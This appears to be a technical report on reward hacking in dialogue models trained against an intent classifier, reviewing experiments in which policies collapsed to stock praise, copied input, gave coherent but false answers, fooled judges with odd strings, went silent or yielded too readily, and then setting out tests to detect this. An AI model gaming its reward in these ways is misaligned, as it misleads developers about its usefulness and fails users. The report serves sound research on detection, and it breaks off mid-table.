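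Khalifa and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind under a classifier's score. They trained GPT-2 to meet various requirements, four of which used a classifier. For one of these, the reward was 1 if the classifier labelled a text "very positive". Of 10,000 samples from a policy trained with PPO and a KL penalty, 4,418 were the same text, which began "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Another 3,560 were copies of a second text. Both texts passed the classifier's test, and together they made up about 80% of the output.

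A different training objective compares the policy with the target distribution instead of only maximising reward. Over all 17 requirements tested, it gave more varied texts than PPO with a KL penalty but a slightly lower pass rate. The experiment shows that adding a KL penalty to PPO is not enough to rule out collapse. It doesn't establish how often dialogue models collapse, because the policies wrote free-standing text rather than replies.

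### Praise for every film

Ramamurthy and colleagues tested the penalty's effect more closely in their film-review experiment by varying its strength. GPT-2 received up to 64 tokens of a review and wrote the next 48, with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. The training program again adjusted β to keep the policy near a chosen KL distance from the reference model, and a larger target distance meant a looser penalty. The results are averages over five training runs.

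| Setting | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Word pairs used only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| PPO, target distance 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| PPO, target distance 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| PPO, target distance 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| PPO, no penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

Without the penalty, the model scored higher on sentiment, but its text was much more repetitive. Ramamurthy and colleagues report that it learned to produce phrases like "worth watching" regardless of context. When prompted with a thoughtful review of Ingmar Bergman's *Shame*, a bleak drama about war, it continued with "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" and then repeated the recommendation.

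On five-point scales, removing the penalty raised readers' ratings of positive sentiment from 3.58 to 4.36 and lowered their ratings of coherence from 3.46 to 3.16. Since readers also found the text more positive, classifier error can't explain most of the gain in the classifier's score. The problem was that the label "positive" doesn't specify whether the praise fits the review, and an intent label likewise doesn't specify whether a reply fits the conversation.

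The penalty reduced this behaviour without removing it. Even with the penalty, a model trained with NLPO continued a review of an Al Pacino performance with "Highly recommend. Highly recommend!" Discounting the reward mattered almost as much as the penalty. Ramamurthy and colleagues normally discounted it so that earlier tokens in a continuation received less. When they gave every token full credit, PPO's perplexity rose to 41.0, about as high as without a penalty, while the sentiment score was only 0.651. Basic GRPO also gives every token the same credit, although this experiment did not test it.

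### The penalty depends on the reference model

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, including its faults. Ramamurthy and colleagues saw this in two other tasks, writing a sentence from a list of concepts and describing a table in words. The untrained reference model was bad at both, and policies trained from it learned to repeat parts of the input. In their main discussion, they attribute this repetition to the KL penalty, which pushed the policy towards the reference model's nonsense. The repetition stopped when they first trained the model to imitate human examples and used that version as the reference.

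Their appendix instead explains the concept task's result by saying that the policy repeated the concepts to maximise its reward. They subtracted a point from the reward when the output overlapped with the prompt. Both explanations are probably partly right. The KL penalty's initial coefficient was only 0.001 on this task, so it was weak at least at the start. But before any training, the model's output already contained 91% of the required concepts and shared almost none of the longer phrases in the human sentences, which suggests that it was already listing its input. The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so bad outputs that score well become more common, while a good sentence that the reference model almost never produces stays rare.

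Imitation training is a sensible first step for a dialogue model because it makes relevant replies more likely before the reward has any effect. But if the imitation model often gives vague replies and then serves as the reference model, the policy can keep giving them just as often without penalty, because the penalty applies only to moving away from the reference. The penalty is the same for a move towards more specific advice than people usually gave as for an equally large move towards nonsense.

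Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which limits both the damage from errors in the reward and any real improvement. The developer cannot find the right value by watching the reward, because it is nearly always higher when β is lower.

The penalty may also add little beyond what early stopping achieves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, at the same KL distance from the reference model, policies trained with an explicit penalty earn more proxy reward than policies trained without one, but no more true reward. If this holds for intent match, a developer who compares two such policies by pass rate would prefer the penalised one even though its replies are no better.

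### When a proxy cannot be hacked

The worked examples depend on chosen numbers, but a theorem by Skalse and colleagues almost rules out a proxy that is safe whatever the numbers. Unless one of the two rewards is constant, an intent-match reward is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as usefulness does.

In a conversation with three possible replies, a policy is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, which corresponds to a point in a triangle. The pass rate and average usefulness are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so policies with the same pass rate lie on a straight line, as do policies with the same usefulness. Unless the two sets of lines are parallel, there is always a direction in which the pass rate rises and usefulness falls.

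Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when the policies are restricted to those with close to the best possible proxy reward, or to those that nearly always choose the same action. It applies to any set of policies that has some volume in the space of possible policies. A limit on KL distance from the reference model still leaves such a set, so it does not make the proxy unhackable, though it does make large losses harder.

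The exception is when there is only a finite list of policies with real differences in behaviour. There is then always some informative proxy that differs from the true reward but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. This could apply to a developer who only chooses between a few saved models, though it does not follow from the theorem that intent match would be such a proxy.

In a toy example Skalse and colleagues use to illustrate the condition, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot only decides which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward can safely leave things out only if their combined importance is less than that of anything it includes. Intent match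 leaves out relevance, correctness and specificity, which together matter far more to a customer than whether the reply is a directive.

The theorem assumes a finite set of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that its definition of hackability is strict. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if training would never find the harmful policies, or if the loss is tiny. They conclude that developers must limit the available policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or find an approach that does not maximise a reward.

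### Proxies that fit only the reference model

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have already seen. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drove normally. But when the researchers trained a policy to maximise average speed, its cars blocked the motorway's entrances. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

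*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which it describes as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Laidlaw's definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and a soft intent score can easily meet this requirement. Suppose half of the reference model's replies are useless and fail with a score of 0.05, a quarter are useful and score 0.80, and a quarter are useless stock phrases that score 0.99. The correlation between score and usefulness is 0.44, so the score looks like a reasonable proxy. The table applies the formula for the best policy.

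| β | Average soft score | Useful replies | Improvement that the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.47 | 25% | – |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 34% | 6 points |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 28% | 2 points |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 13% | None |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | Under 0.1% | None |

At first, training mostly replaces failing replies, and usefulness improves. Once few failing replies remain, the score can rise further only if stock phrases replace useful replies. Skalse and colleagues mention experiments in which the true reward similarly rose at first, then suddenly collapsed.

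The last column uses a theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues. With ρ for the correlation under the base policy, and with gains in both rewards measured in standard deviations under that policy, it states that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of distance between the policy and the base policy. If the right-hand side is positive, usefulness must have improved. To check this, a developer can estimate ρ by having people rate a sample of the reference model's replies, and then estimate χ².

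The theorem requires that the policy produce only replies that the base policy could also produce, which language models normally satisfy because they give every token some probability. Applying it also requires a good estimate of the correlation between passing and usefulness, and pooling different kinds of conversation can make that estimate misleading. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of easy and hard conversations. In the easy ones, 90% of replies pass, and 80% of passing replies are useful, compared with 90% of failing ones. In the hard ones, 10% of replies pass, and 10% of passing replies are useful, compared with 20% of failing ones. Over both kinds, 73% of passing replies are useful, compared with 27% of failing ones, so the correlation is clearly positive. Yet within each kind, passing replies are less often useful, and raising the pass rate to 100% in both lowers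 the overall share of useful replies from 50% to 45%.

The theorem also suggests replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ². KL averages the logarithm of the factor by which each reply's probability has grown, while χ² averages the proportional increase. A reply that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 999 to the χ² average. χ² therefore penalises a policy much more for making a rare phrase common, but a stock phrase that was already common can still become more common with little penalty.

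Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and χ² penalties on a language model, with a small preference reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The median true reward was 16.37 before training. After training, it was 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. Both penalties prevented a large loss, but the difference of 0.13 between them is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty, which was 0.27. They also selected the best coefficients by the true reward, which a developer with only a classifier's score could not do. They found that a policy could hack the larger model too with enough optimisation, so it was an imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

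## Kinds of replies that score well without helping

The formula for the best policy predicts that useless replies with high scores will become more common, but not what they will look like. Researchers have seen several kinds of these replies while training dialogue models on narrow rewards.

The seven experiments below took their rewards from scorers such as a count of food words, a measure of overlap with a document, or a classifier that judged whether a reply was coherent. None used a classifier of the reply's intent. But like an intent classifier, each of these scorers checks one thing and ignores the rest, so the same kinds of failure could appear under an intent-match reward. The numerical results don't transfer to that setting, because they depend on the scorer, the model and the length of training.

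The table gives an invented example of each kind of reply to the message "My card was charged twice. What should I do?" An intent classifier would probably label all six replies as directives, the target intent.

| What the reply does | Example | Why it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the conversation | "Try to get more sleep this week." | It has nothing to do with the payment. |
| Copies text | "Customers should check their statements every month." | It comes from the shop's help page but doesn't answer the question. |
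| Fits the question but is false | "Pay once more and the bank will cancel the other two." | The advice would cost the customer money. |
| Shows the marks of the label | "Please you should bank please." | It has the words of an instruction but no clear meaning. |
| Says almost nothing | "Wait." | The customer doesn't learn what to wait for. |
| Gives way | "Do whatever you think is best." | It hands the problem back to the customer. |

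### Ignoring the conversation

In *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021) trained a chatbot to influence what the other speaker said next. During training, the other speaker was a second chatbot with fixed parameters. In separate experiments, they rewarded the first chatbot for making the second one's answers longer, giving them a chosen emotion, or filling them with words from a chosen list, such as foods. They also rewarded coherence, which they measured as the probability that a separate GPT-2 model gave to the first chatbot's reply in that conversation.

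When the reward counted food words, the chatbot usually ended up asking, "What is your favorite food?", whatever the other speaker had said. Su and colleagues then had 19 people answer the chatbot's replies and rate their relevance from 1 to 5. The food-word score of people's answers rose from 0.05 to 0.68 after training, while relevance fell from 3.10 to 1.53. The score was accurate, since people did mention food more often. But the reward didn't require the question to suit the conversation, which is the same problem as an under-specified label. An intent classifier would also correctly label this reply a question, so the reply would pass wherever the target intent was a question.

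Without the coherence term, the replies were nearly identical to one another, and their perplexity given the conversation rose from about 50 before training to over 10,000. With the term, the perplexity of the chatbot that people rated was only 72, but they still rated its relevance at half the original level.

The chatbot also learned tricks that worked only on its training partner. One version raised the average length of its partner's answers from 3.7 words to 10.1. But people answered that version with an average of 2.7 words, fewer than the 5.8 they gave the untrained chatbot.

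The experiments on emotion are a partial counterexample. Their reward came from an emotion classifier, up to 82% accurate, that scored how close the other speaker's answer was to a target emotion. Su and colleagues chose anxiety as the target for the human test, and the relevance of the chatbot's replies rose from 3.10 to between 3.21 and 4.21, depending on its training partner. Training on a classifier's score therefore doesn't always make replies less relevant. But in two of the four versions, people's answers were further from anxiety than with the untrained chatbot, so the effect on people was unreliable. Relevance is also only one part of usefulness, since a relevant reply can still make someone anxious.

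A classifier can compare a reply with another text and still take no account of the conversation. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave a chatbot a persona made up of short facts, such as owning a cat called Tom. A classifier compared each reply with each fact and estimated the probabilities that the reply expressed the fact, contradicted it or did neither. The reward was the highest probability of expressing a fact minus the highest probability of contradicting one. The classifier was not given the message being answered, so a mention of Tom would score well in response to any question.

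Training on this reward alone raised the share of replies that expressed a persona fact from 13.2% to 17.1% and lowered the share of contradictions from 12.1% to 7.2%. But perplexity rose from 34.5 to 41.3, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.082 to 0.052. The replies also became less similar in meaning to what a person had said at the same point. People rated only the complete system, so the evidence for this decline in quality comes only from automatic metrics.

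Song and colleagues measured consistency with a different classifier from the one they used in training, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from exploiting the training classifier's errors, although both classifiers learned from the same dataset and may share some mistakes. An under-specified reward explains the result better, because consistency did not require a loss of quality. When the researchers also rewarded replies for sounding natural, perplexity fell to 29.9 and the share of replies that expressed a persona fact rose further, to 19.1%.

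The persona reward also gave little credit to many good replies. About half of the human replies in the test set neither expressed nor contradicted a persona fact, often because they were greetings or questions.

Both experiments used small models, like the one that learned to praise every film. A current model would start with much more relevant replies, but it would still receive the same reward if its replies stopped depending on the conversation.

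### Copying

*Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan, 2026) describes a simulated patient for training counsellors who treat substance use disorder (SUD). The model's prompt contained a patient history, a psychological feature to express, such as a belief or a coping strategy, and a question from the counsellor. To make the answers draw on the feature and the question, the researchers used GRPO with a reward that grew as more of the model's attention went to those two parts of the prompt. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier tokens as it produces the next one.

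The researchers also trained versions of the model on parts of the reward. When rewarded only for attention to the question, the model often repeated the question instead of answering it. The word overlap between its replies and the question was 0.647 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.093 under the complete reward. When the model was rewarded only for attention to the psychological feature, its replies' overlap with the text of that feature was 0.532, compared with 0.056 under the complete reward. Naduvilakandy and colleagues read the replies, confirmed that many were copies or near copies, and called this reward hacking.

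The attention score accurately showed that the model concentrated on the right text, but a model can do that without answering the question. An intent-match reward favors copying the last message whenever that message already has the target intent. For example, if the person in the recorded conversation responded to "What should I do?" with a clarifying question, a chatbot that repeated "What should I do?" would pass because both replies are questions.

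The complete reward also penalised replies of fewer than 40 words. This penalty may have been enough to stop the copying, since more than 94% of the replies from the two attention-only versions were under 40 words. A version trained on length alone copied as little as the complete system did, with overlaps of 0.047 and 0.081. These figures give little sign that the attention term improved the final model.

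In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) trained a "teacher bot" to explain a passage to someone who couldn't see it. One version was rewarded for coverage, meaning how much each reply increased the word overlap between the conversation and the passage. It learned to copy sentences from the passage whether or not they answered the question. Asked what Concorde was famous for, it gave the years the aircraft first flew and entered service.

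On Wikipedia passages, the coverage reward raised the bot's overlap with the passage from 48 to 75 out of 100. People's ratings of coherence fell from 2.07 to 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 3, but their ratings of overall quality rose from 1.84 to 2.12 on a scale from 0 to 3. Overall quality also rose for news articles and research paper abstracts. After talking to the bot, people could fill in 46% of the missing facts in sentences from the Wikipedia passages, up from 30%.

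By these ratings, the coverage reward made the bot more useful, so this is not reward hacking even under the wider definition. The rating scheme somewhat favoured this result, because the overall score dropped by a point if the evaluator had learned too little to answer the test questions. Still, the bot was meant to pass on information, and copied sentences contain plenty of it. A sentence copied from a help page is much less likely to be useful to the customer with the duplicate charge, who has one specific problem.

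Cai and colleagues also found that copying is hard to notice when the user's message is vague. If someone says "Tell me more about the drug", almost any sentence from an article about the drug is a reasonable answer.

### Fitting the question but getting it wrong

Cai and colleagues rewarded another version of the teacher bot with a soft score, which was a classifier's probability that the bot's reply was coherent. They trained the classifier on conversations about Wikipedia passages, using the reply a person gave at each point as a coherent example and later replies from the same conversation as incoherent ones. This is probably the closest of the seven experiments to an intent-match reward, because a classifier with fixed parameters labels the model's own reply.

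The table compares the bot before and after training on this reward alone.

| Passages | Classifier's coherence score | People's coherence rating (1–3) | Readability (1–3) | Overall quality (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.503 → 0.807 | 2.07 → 2.42 | 2.79 → 2.81 | 1.84 → 2.34 |
| News articles | 0.521 → 0.845 | 2.28 → 2.40 | 2.67 → 2.48 | 1.87 → 1.93 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.565 → 0.806 | 1.58 → 1.82 | 2.55 → 2.26 | 1.40 → 1.25 |

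The classifier's score rose by a similar amount on all three kinds of passage, but overall quality improved clearly on Wikipedia, hardly changed on news and fell on paper abstracts. A developer who tracked only the classifier's score would have missed these differences.

One explanation is that the classifier became less reliable on text unlike the conversations it was trained on. But the bot was also trained on conversations about Wikipedia, and Cai and colleagues point out that its simulated student had trouble responding to technical material. The experiment can't separate these causes. Each human rating is an average over only about 32 conversations, so the 0.15 drop on paper abstracts could also be due to chance.

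When asked in one sample what Concorde was famous for, this version answered, "Concorde is famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04." The reply repeats the words of the question and stays on its subject, but it is wrong, because the passage had described a top speed of more than twice the speed of sound. The label is under-specified here, since a reply can seem coherent and still be false.

The classifier's training data probably made the problem worse. Its incoherent examples were all sensible sentences that people had written for a different point in the conversation, so the classifier had no garbled or false sentences to learn from. A classifier trained on DailyDialog has the same limitation.

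### Showing the marks of the label

Some replies score well because they contain features that usually go with the right label. In *Limitation Learning*, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025) trained a small dialogue model on lines from films. Its reward came from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell human replies from the model's own. The discriminator and the model trained alternately, so the model had to keep finding new ways to pass as human.

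Each reply had at most five tokens. The replies with the highest rewards tended to combine a word with a question mark, while those with the lowest were often only question marks. When one character demanded that another speak a certain language, a high-scoring reply began "no said speak" and ended with "?!". Kasmanoff and Zalkikar concluded that the discriminator had learned to give higher rewards to replies containing both words and punctuation. They also tested random strings of five tokens, most of which scored low, but a few nonsensical ones received high rewards.

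The cause here is classifier error, since a careful reader would not mistake such strings for human speech. A handful of examples from a very small model is weak evidence of how often a modern classifier would make this mistake, but an intent classifier could plausibly learn the same kind of shortcut. Question marks and words like "what" are excellent signs of a question in DailyDialog, so a classifier can label most human questions correctly by relying on them. It could then give the maximum score to a string like "What she bank?"

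A much larger and more recent system had a similar problem. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters and wanted it to sound less like a machine. They first prompted an existing language model to judge whether each reply came from a person or a machine. The reward kept rising during training while the chatbot produced strange text that the judge classified as human.

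Zhang and colleagues collected these outputs and used them to test several leading language models as judges. They report that the models did poorly, and suggest this is because developers train them to be helpful and harmless, not to recognise how people talk. A capable judge can therefore be easy to fool if its task is unusual. The experiment shows that a larger policy doesn't solve the problem, because a policy with better command of language can also search for the judge's mistakes.

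The team then trained its own judge. When the judge's training examples were single sentences without any conversation, the chatbot's replies became "humanlike" in style but inconsistent in meaning, which Zhang and colleagues call a typical form of reward hacking. The cause differs from that of the strange text. A person could well have written these sentences, so the judge's label was defensible, but it didn't measure whether they made sense at that point in the conversation. An intent classifier that reads only the reply has the same limitation, and a fluent policy can exploit it without writing anything that looks odd.

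### Saying nothing

Silence can score well if the reward mainly penalises mistakes. In *STEERDUPLEX*, Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. They used automatic checks to reward it for stopping when the user interrupted, waiting during the user's pauses and carrying on when the user only said something like "mm-hm". A model that never spoke could get credit for stopping at every interruption, because it was always silent when the user talked. The researchers therefore gave this credit only if the model had been speaking beforehand.

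Tyagi and colleagues trained separate models on one reward each and examined 96 outputs from each model. The model trained only for promptness earned a reward of 0.670 but scored zero on a general test of conversational behaviour, and 25 of its outputs were empty. The models trained for text content, speech delivery and audio quality produced 47, 41 and 41 empty outputs, respectively. A model trained on a combination of the rewards produced only 4 and scored 0.371 on the general test.

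These counts show that training on a single reward did not prevent empty outputs. They are weaker evidence that empty outputs scored well on those rewards, because an empty output should score badly on both content and promptness. Some may come from training that went wrong in other ways.

A text chatbot can also give an empty reply by ending it immediately. An intent classifier would still have to give that reply one of its four labels. If it always labeled empty replies "inform", a policy that never wrote anything would earn an average reward of about 0.34 on Ramamurthy and colleagues' task, even with a METEOR score of zero. That is almost as much as the 0.37 GPT-2 earned before reinforcement learning.

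### Giving way too easily

A model can also score well by yielding to the user too readily. The main speech model in *STEERDUPLEX* received rewards both for stopping when the user interrupted and for continuing when the user only signalled that they were listening. During training, the interruption reward rose from 0.450 to 0.793, but the model got worse at continuing after an "mm-hm", and the time it kept talking fell from 3.2 seconds to 2.0.

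Tyagi and colleagues chose a version of the model from before this decline, but it still showed some of the problem. In one set of everyday tasks, 32.3% of its utterances ended while the other speaker was talking, up from 23.6% before reinforcement learning. Its utterances averaged 23.0 words, compared with 22.1 before, so checking their length would not have revealed the change.

Stopping is the right response to a real interruption, but the model learned to stop more often than the situation required. The automatic checks could be entirely accurate and still allow this. The researchers suspect that the rewards for stopping and continuing interfered with each other, though their measurements don't establish how.

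In a text chatbot, the equivalent is agreeing to everything. DailyDialog's commissive label makes this easy because it covers both accepting and refusing a request. Suppose a customer asks, "Could you refund me today?", and the recorded reply is, "Sorry, we can't do that until the parcel arrives." The target intent is commissive, so a chatbot that replies, "Sure, I'll do that now", earns the full intent reward even though it promises a refund that the recorded reply refused.

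## Detecting the problem before, during and after training

Before training starts, a developer can look for useless replies that score well, because the classifier already exists and scoring a few thousand texts takes little compute. The developer still needs to check during and after training to find out whether the policy has learned to produce such replies and how often it does so.

### Before training: score replies that should fail

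The first check needs a list of bad replies. The developer writes about twenty stock phrases for each intent, such as "You should do something about that" for directives and "I'll see what I can do" for commissives. The developer then shuffles the words of human replies to make garbled text, and adds an empty reply, a lone question mark and a copy of the user's last message. The classifier scores each bad reply in a few hundred recorded conversations with the matching target intent, along with the human replies to the same conversations.

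Stock phrases that score as well as human replies, or better, are a bad sign. If human replies pass 80% of the time and stock phrases pass 98%, the policy can gain 18 percentage points by switching from human-like replies to stock phrases. However, the high score may be deserved, because a stock phrase is sometimes a good reply, as "What do you mean?" is to a confusing message. To check, someone should read about fifty of the conversations and count those in which the phrase would have helped.

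High scores on garbled text suggest classifier error, but even a good classifier will pass some of it because it has no label for nonsense. Short replies such as "Tomorrow, maybe" can also still make sense after shuffling, so the test should use replies of at least six words. The classifier's confidence is more informative than its label. If shuffled replies often get a probability above 0.9, the classifier is probably responding to single words and ignoring how they fit together. The developer should check the highest scores among several thousand garbled texts as well as the average, because a policy can exploit a single high-scoring string.

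Wang and colleagues apply the same idea during training with a method called Evaluator Stress Tests, which makes controlled changes to the policy's replies to see how they affect the score. For an intent-match reward, a useful change would be to replace names, times and places with vague words. If the score stays the same, the policy isn't being rewarded for keeping those details.

### Before training: move each reply to another conversation

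In the shuffled-context test, the developer pairs each reply with a randomly chosen conversation and scores it again. Almost every reply is useless in the wrong conversation, so a reward that tracks usefulness should fall sharply.

The new conversation must have the same target intent as the old one, or the score will fall simply because the target has changed. With DailyDialog's mix of intents, moving human replies to random conversations would lower their pass rate from 100% to about 32%, even with a perfect classifier that never reads the conversation. A developer who saw that drop might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses context.

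With matched targets, a classifier that reads only the reply will give the same score as before. A reward that includes METEOR will fall a little. If a reply's METEOR score drops from 0.2 to 0.1, Ramamurthy and colleagues' reward falls by 0.025, which is small compared with the 0.75 for passing.

A correct intent label should usually stay the same when an utterance is moved to another conversation, since "What time does it open?" is a question in any conversation. An unchanged score therefore doesn't mean that the classifier is faulty, but the reward will need another part to check relevance.

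### Before training: compare the best of sixteen with a random reply

The next test simulates a small amount of optimisation without any training. For each of a few hundred conversations, the developer draws 16 replies from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one and one of the 16 chosen at random. Readers see the two replies side by side, in random order and without scores, and choose the more helpful one.

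*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that choosing the best of n replies gives a KL divergence from the reference model of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this bound is about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The actual divergence can be much smaller. If the score is pass/fail and 40% of replies pass, the passing replies tie for first place. Choosing among them at random is nearly the same as sampling only replies that pass, which gives a divergence of about 0.92 nats.

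If readers like the random reply as often as the top-scoring one, either the score is not selecting for usefulness or all 16 replies are about equally good. To find out which, readers can choose the best of the 16 themselves in about thirty conversations. If other readers don't prefer those choices to random replies either, the replies are too similar in quality for the test to show whether the score selects for usefulness. If readers prefer the random reply to the top-scoring one, even light training may do harm.

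A good result offers limited reassurance, because choosing the best of 16 replies can make a reply at most 16 times as likely, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. If the top-scoring stock phrases make up 1% of the reference model's replies, they will be chosen in about 15% of conversations, which readers would notice. If they make up 0.01%, they will be chosen in at most 0.16%, and readers will probably never see one. Larger groups help only slowly, since 256 replies per conversation raise the KL bound to only 4.55 nats.

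### During training: plot the reward beside other measures

The reward nearly always rises during training, so the developer needs other measures to interpret it. The current policy should reply to the same few hundred held-out conversations at regular intervals, with the same sampling settings each time. Otherwise a change in the conversations or settings could look like a change in the policy.

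| Measure | Bad sign | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| KL distance from the reference model | It keeps growing after the reward has levelled off | The policy is learning a new but useful style |
| Words per reply | Replies shrink to a few words or approach the length limit | The reference model rambled or was too brief |
| Share of replies that duplicate another reply | It rises | More of the replies are greetings or thanks |
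| Distinct word pairs, divided by all word pairs | The ratio falls | Replies have become longer, so more pairs recur |
| Spread over intents | One intent replaces the others | The reference model overused another intent |
| Pass rate from a second classifier | It stays flat while the reward rises | The second classifier is less accurate on these conversations |
| Dependence on the conversation | It falls | Replies have become more concise |

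KL distance alone is a poor way to detect reward hacking. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a simple trick, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on the overall KL penalty. Suppose the reference model opens 10% of its replies with a stock phrase and the policy opens all of them with it. If nothing else changes, this adds only 2.3 nats per reply. Harmless shifts of 0.1 nats on each of 23 tokens would add up to the same distance.

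The effective number of intents, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each intent's share of the replies, summarizes how evenly replies are spread over intents. It equals 4 if the four intents are equally common and 1 if only one remains. For DailyDialog's human utterances it is about 3.5. A policy that gave information 90% of the time and asked questions otherwise would score 1.4. The overall figure can stay high even when replies lose variety within each kind of conversation, so the developer should also sample eight replies to the same message and check whether any differ in intent.

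A second intent classifier can reveal the first one's errors but not an under-specified label, because both classifiers would be right about the intent. The second classifier should learn from different conversations, labelled by different people, so that it is less likely to share the first one's mistakes. Before training the dialogue model, the developer should run both classifiers on human replies to find out how often they disagree for ordinary reasons, such as different rules for commissives.

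The measure in the last row of the table helps with this weakness. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, estimate a reply's relevance by how much its perplexity falls when the conversation is included. A specific answer about a duplicate card payment is much more predictable after the customer's question than without it. A stock phrase is about equally predictable either way, so its perplexity falls little. The developer can compute this with the frozen reference model. A reply that repeats the question or gives false advice can still score well, because the measure only reflects how closely the reply is tied to the conversation.

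### The pattern that should stop a run

Training should stop when the reward keeps rising over several evaluations while a quality measure that is not part of the reward keeps falling. The table shows an invented run with this pattern.

| Updates | KL distance (nats) | Pass rate | Second classifier's pass rate | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44% | 42% | 0.60 |
| 200 | 2 | 52% | 49% | 0.58 |
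| 400 | 5 | 61% | 50% | 0.49 |
| 600 | 9 | 72% | 46% | 0.33 |

Up to update 200, both pass rates rise by similar amounts and variety hardly changes. Between 200 and 400, the first classifier's pass rate rises nine points and the second's rises one, which is a reason to start reading replies. By 600, the second pass rate is falling and almost half the variety is gone. The developer should stop training here, go back to the version from update 200, and compare its replies with the latest ones in the same conversations.

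If the label is under-specified, the two pass rates may rise together throughout training. The warning signs would then be more duplicate replies and replies that depend less on the conversation. In some cases no automatic measure will change, so someone should read about thirty replies at every evaluation, even when the plots look good.

The developer should decide before the run how large a fall in each measure counts as a problem. Repeating the evaluation on an unchanged model with different random samples shows how much each measure varies by chance.

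These measures are useful only while they remain independent of the reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning and a diagnostic designed to detect when the model was exploiting surface features of its answers. The diagnostic shared features with the reward. Before training, the diagnostic's values ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 for both right and wrong answers. After training, nearly all the values were close to 0.99, and almost all the answers were wrong. Accuracy fell on all 16 legal tasks and reached zero on nine. The paper concludes that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors.

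With an intent-match reward, the classifier's own confidence is not an independent sign of quality, and neither is METEOR if it is part of the reward. A measure can also lose its independence gradually. Wang and colleagues warn that a diagnostic comes under optimisation pressure when developers use it to decide when to stop training or add it to the training objective. For example, a developer who saves twenty versions of a policy and picks the one that scores best on a second classifier has already optimised for that score a little. Developers should therefore leave at least one measure unused until the end.

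### After training: read the highest-scoring replies first

The developer should read the highest-scoring replies first, because training pushes the policy towards them and exploits are likely to be among them. Under a hard score, all passing replies tie, so the developer can rank them by the classifier's probability. Grouping replies by their opening words makes repetition easy to see, and would have immediately exposed the collapse in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

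The main warning sign is that the trained model's hundred highest-scoring replies are full of ones that would fit any conversation. But the highest-scoring human replies may also be formulaic, so the developer should read the top hundred from people and from the reference model as well. A problem that is equally common in all three lists did not come from reinforcement learning.

The highest-scoring replies show what kinds of exploit exist but exaggerate how common they are. A random sample gives a fair estimate of their frequency. If 5% of replies contain an exploit, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% do, the sample needs to be about 300 for the same chance. People reading the replies should not see the scores, since a score of 0.99 may make a reply look better than it is.

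A few dozen of the lowest-scoring replies are also worth reading, in case the reward has been penalising good clarifying questions.

A language model can read far more replies than people can and flag suspicious ones for human review. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested unmodified language models as detectors on examples from eleven public datasets. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hacked example above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On open-ended tasks, the models ranged from 0.817 to 0.962, but the four strongest were less accurate on two datasets in which a model uses tools over many turns. Fine-tuning improved the average, though unevenly, and the gains did not carry over to other kinds of task. A developer should therefore test a detector on a hundred or so hand-labelled replies from the actual policy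 before relying on it.

### Published detectors and the access they need

Researchers have also proposed more specialised detectors. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used trap instructions. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looked for outliers inside a reward model called InfoRM. The energy-loss study looked inside the policy, and *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) looked at how language models represent replies written by other models or people. None of these studies tested an intent classifier as the reward.

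| Detector | Access needed | What the researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Trap instructions | The policy's replies | Rewards from scripts and LLM judges |
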